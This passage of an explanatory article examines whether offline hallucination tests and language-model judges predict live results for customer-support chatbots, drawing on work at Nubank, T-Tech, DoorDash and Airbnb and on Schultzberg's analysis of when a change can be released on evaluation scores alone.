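| Imitates GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% | 82.2% |
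| Imitates operators | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.2% | 78.6% |

The gap between the first two bots' live results is small enough to be due to chance, although the judge flagged GPT-5.5's answers about twice as often. The final bot also closed more conversations than the version imitating GPT-5.5, even though it scored lower on addressing the customer's need.

### Nubank's successive versions

Nubank has stronger evidence that offline scores can track live results. Gupta and colleagues tested successive versions (V0 to V10) of a bot that answers questions about card deliveries. For each version, they measured how much the average failure rate on their offline checks and customer satisfaction in the bank's recommendation survey had changed since V0, then compared the two changes.

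Versions with fewer offline failures had more satisfied customers. V8 and V10 cut the failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points and raised satisfaction by 37 points. V6 hardly improved offline, and its satisfaction score hardly changed. The share of customers who got help without an operator followed a similar pattern. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a team can improve its bot offline and expect customers to notice.

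The conclusion is plausible for this bot, but it rests on only ten comparisons with a baseline, and the versions differed in much more than the accuracy of their answers. V0 could only search the knowledge base and transfer customers to an operator. Later versions gained a step-by-step procedure, access to delivery tracking, a way to detect frustrated customers and the ability to reissue a card. Two of the versions were also used to compare different underlying models. One offline check was whether the bot had failed to reissue a card, so adding the reissue tool could both reduce offline failures and please customers without making any of the bot's statements more accurate.

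Most of the checks, such as those for conciseness and collecting the delivery address, didn't test for hallucination. The delivery-data check came closest to testing factual accuracy.

Nubank also used the offline scores to reject unpromising versions before customers saw them. This filtering probably didn't create the correlation, since narrowing the range of scores usually makes a correlation look weaker. But nobody knows how customers would have reacted to the rejected versions, some of which may have been better than their scores suggested.

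Results from the company's other bots show that the size of an offline improvement poorly predicts the size of the live one. A debt-management bot gained 40 points in satisfaction while its offline failures fell by only 3.5 points. A credit-limit bot gained 4.5 points in satisfaction, although two of its offline failure rates fell by 15 and 11 points. Each bot had its own checks, so the drops in their failure rates aren't directly comparable.

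Some similar evidence comes from outside customer support. *A/B Agent* (2026) tests a system that proposes strategies for companies to try in live experiments. A language model's overall scores for the proposals correlated with the live results at 0.67, and its correctness scores at 0.74. But such comparisons need a sensible baseline. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that the new design usually wins in published collections of web-page experiments, so a judge that always prefers the new design would be right 75–85% of the time. Nubank generally intended its later versions to be better than its earlier ones, so a useful test has to do better than always favouring the later version.

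### When a test could replace a live trial

According to *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a company that wants to release a change without a live trial needs more than agreement between the judge and human raters. It also needs records of many past changes, showing how much each one moved the offline score and the live outcome. From these records it can estimate the probability that a change with a given offline improvement will fail to help customers or will harm them.

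Schultzberg works through an example of an invented support bot with 200 past changes. The live outcome is the share of problems the bot resolves without an operator or a repeat contact within seven days. True offline improvements explain 60% of the variation in true live improvements, a fairly strong relationship. If the company accepts a 10% risk of releasing a change that doesn't help, it can release a change without a live trial if the offline score rises by at least 2.9 percentage points, and drop the change if the score falls by 3.0 points or more. In the example, 14% of changes meet the release threshold and 6% meet the drop threshold, so the other 80% still need a live trial.

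These thresholds assume that the company knows the true relationship. In simulations where the company estimated the relationship from 100 past changes and aimed for a 5% risk, the actual risk exceeded 5% in a fifth of cases. Nubank's card-delivery comparison had only ten changes.

The past changes also have to be of the same kind as the new one. Suppose the shop makes two kinds of change, rewording instructions and adding tools. Within each kind, the offline score might not predict the live result. But if new tools generally raise both the score and customer satisfaction more than rewording does, the score and satisfaction will be strongly correlated across all the changes. In one of Schultzberg's constructed examples, the offline score is unrelated to the live result within each of two groups, but appears to explain 81% of the variation when the groups are combined. This could have happened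 with Nubank's mixture of new tools, new procedures and new models.

Noise, by contrast, can hide a real relationship. In the example of the invented support bot, random error in the offline and live measurements would cut the share of variation in live results that offline results appear to explain from 60% to 24%. So a weak correlation in a company's records doesn't prove that its tests are useless.

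A small bias in the judge can reverse a result. In the same invented example, if the judge recognises 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, a real improvement of two percentage points looks like a decline of a quarter of a point.

### Satisfied customers and true answers

Customer satisfaction and closed conversations are reasonable measures of whether a bot saves work and leaves customers content, but they measure accuracy poorly because a pleasant false answer can do well on both.

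Suppose a new version of the shop's bot starts promising every customer a full refund, including the delivery fee. Fewer customers argue, so the bot closes more conversations. Survey scores rise and repeat contacts within 48 hours fall, because customers have not yet seen the actual refund. The live trial would favour the less accurate bot on all three measures, and the complaints would start after the shop released it to everyone.

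In T-Tech's eight-day trial, the share of reviewed conversations with an error fell by nearly two thirds, but satisfaction stayed about the same. Only around a tenth of conversations received a rating. The new bot's repeat-contact rate was 5.2 points lower than the old bot's after two days but only 2.9 points lower after five, so more of the new bot's customers came back between those two times. Some may have discovered a mistake, though T-Tech doesn't report why they returned.

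In each of four full weeks after the release, the bot closed 84–88% of conversations, up from 80.8% in the trial. But average satisfaction fell from 4.38 in the trial to about 4.1, and reviewers recorded an error in 12.1% of 13,615 consultations during roughly the first month, compared with 9.3% of conversations in the trial. A team tracking only the share of closed conversations would have concluded that the bot was improving. These figures don't prove that it got worse, though, because the mix of customers and the way staff chose conversations for review may have changed.

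Customers may also end a conversation politely after the bot has failed to solve their problem. *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026), written by two engineers at the food-delivery company, includes a sample conversation with a simulated customer whose order never arrived. The customer asks for an $18 refund to their card, but the bot issues $18 in store credit. It admits the mistake but says it can't reverse it. The customer asks where the credit is valid, thanks the bot and leaves, so a count of closed conversations would record this one as a success.

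The shop could send a second survey after the refund arrives, to give customers time to notice a missing €6. It could also compare the amounts and dates its bot promised with what customers later received. The comparison would catch many false promises about refunds even if nobody complained, but it would miss errors that don't show up in the shop's records, such as wrong advice about a warranty.

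A hallucination test can be valuable even if it doesn't predict satisfaction. Schultzberg analysed 183 headline experiments by the media company Upworthy. A language model had rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and differences in clarity explained only about 2% of the variation in the headlines' effect on clicks. The ratings could still be accurate, because a clear headline isn't necessarily a tempting one. To find out whether a hallucination test works, the shop should compare its results with what careful reviewers find in live conversations, and treat satisfaction as a separate question.

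### Returning new failures to the tests

Reviewers and customers will keep finding errors after a release, and several companies have described how they turn these errors into new tests. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) give an example from DoorDash in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*. Staff reading early conversations noticed that the bot misread data fields and suggested policies that didn't exist. The team wrote a yes-or-no hallucination check for a language-model judge and used the failed conversations to build test scenarios in which another model plays the customer.

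The engineers suspected that the bot had trouble following raw records of earlier tool calls. They replaced these with a structured summary and tried dozens of formats, rerunning the tests each time. Hallucinations in the simulations fell by 90%. Before releasing a change like this, the team runs its full set of checks, which also cover matters such as tone, and then an A/B test. Afterwards it applies the same checks to live conversations.

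Warne and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to live conversations, but they don't give a figure. If the same checks are used before and after release, a judge that misses a certain kind of false statement in simulations will probably miss it in live conversations too. The two sets of results would then agree even if customers were still receiving those errors. Detecting them requires human reviewers to read some of the conversations that the judge passed.

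DoorDash has published one numerical comparison between simulated and live conversations. Gong and Bamba report that 46% of 302 simulated conversations about order status ended in a transfer to an operator, compared with 44% of 175 live ones. With samples this small, the true difference could be as large as about 11 points. Similar transfer rates also don't show that the bot was equally accurate in both settings. The simulations took five minutes, while the live conversations took seven hours to collect. Previously, the company released changes to about 1% of users, and staff read the transcripts.

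In *Eval-driven development*, Airbnb engineers Girme, Miller and colleagues describe a similar cycle through a lightly fictionalised case. The team samples 5% of live traffic every day. Simple programs and language-model judges check the sample, and people read whatever these checks flag. Each week a product manager reviews the results, and new kinds of failure lead to new tests.

Researchers at T-Tech used reviewers' comments to train their bot as well as to test it. From the 14 yes-or-no checks they had drawn from those comments, they kept the ten for errors that the bot made often and significantly more often than operators did. They then replaced a general penalty for breaking rules with penalties based on these checks and on failures to address the customer's need. With the new penalties, the share of flagged answers fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share of needs addressed rose from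 60.5% to 70.5%.

A new complaint can also expose a fault in the judge. Suppose a customer reports that the shop's bot promised a free return label that doesn't exist. After confirming the error, the shop adds the conversation to its regression set and checks whether the judge passed the original reply. If it did, the shop also adds the case to the examples it uses to improve the judge's instructions. Otherwise the next version of the bot could make the same promise and pass the new test.

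These routines matter even more if a company starts releasing some changes on test scores alone, because it then stops collecting live results for those changes. Schultzberg simulated a case in which the largest offline improvements suddenly stopped bringing the largest benefits to customers. Live trials of the remaining changes revealed the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the company also ran trials on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released without a live trial, it detected the problem in 96% of runs.
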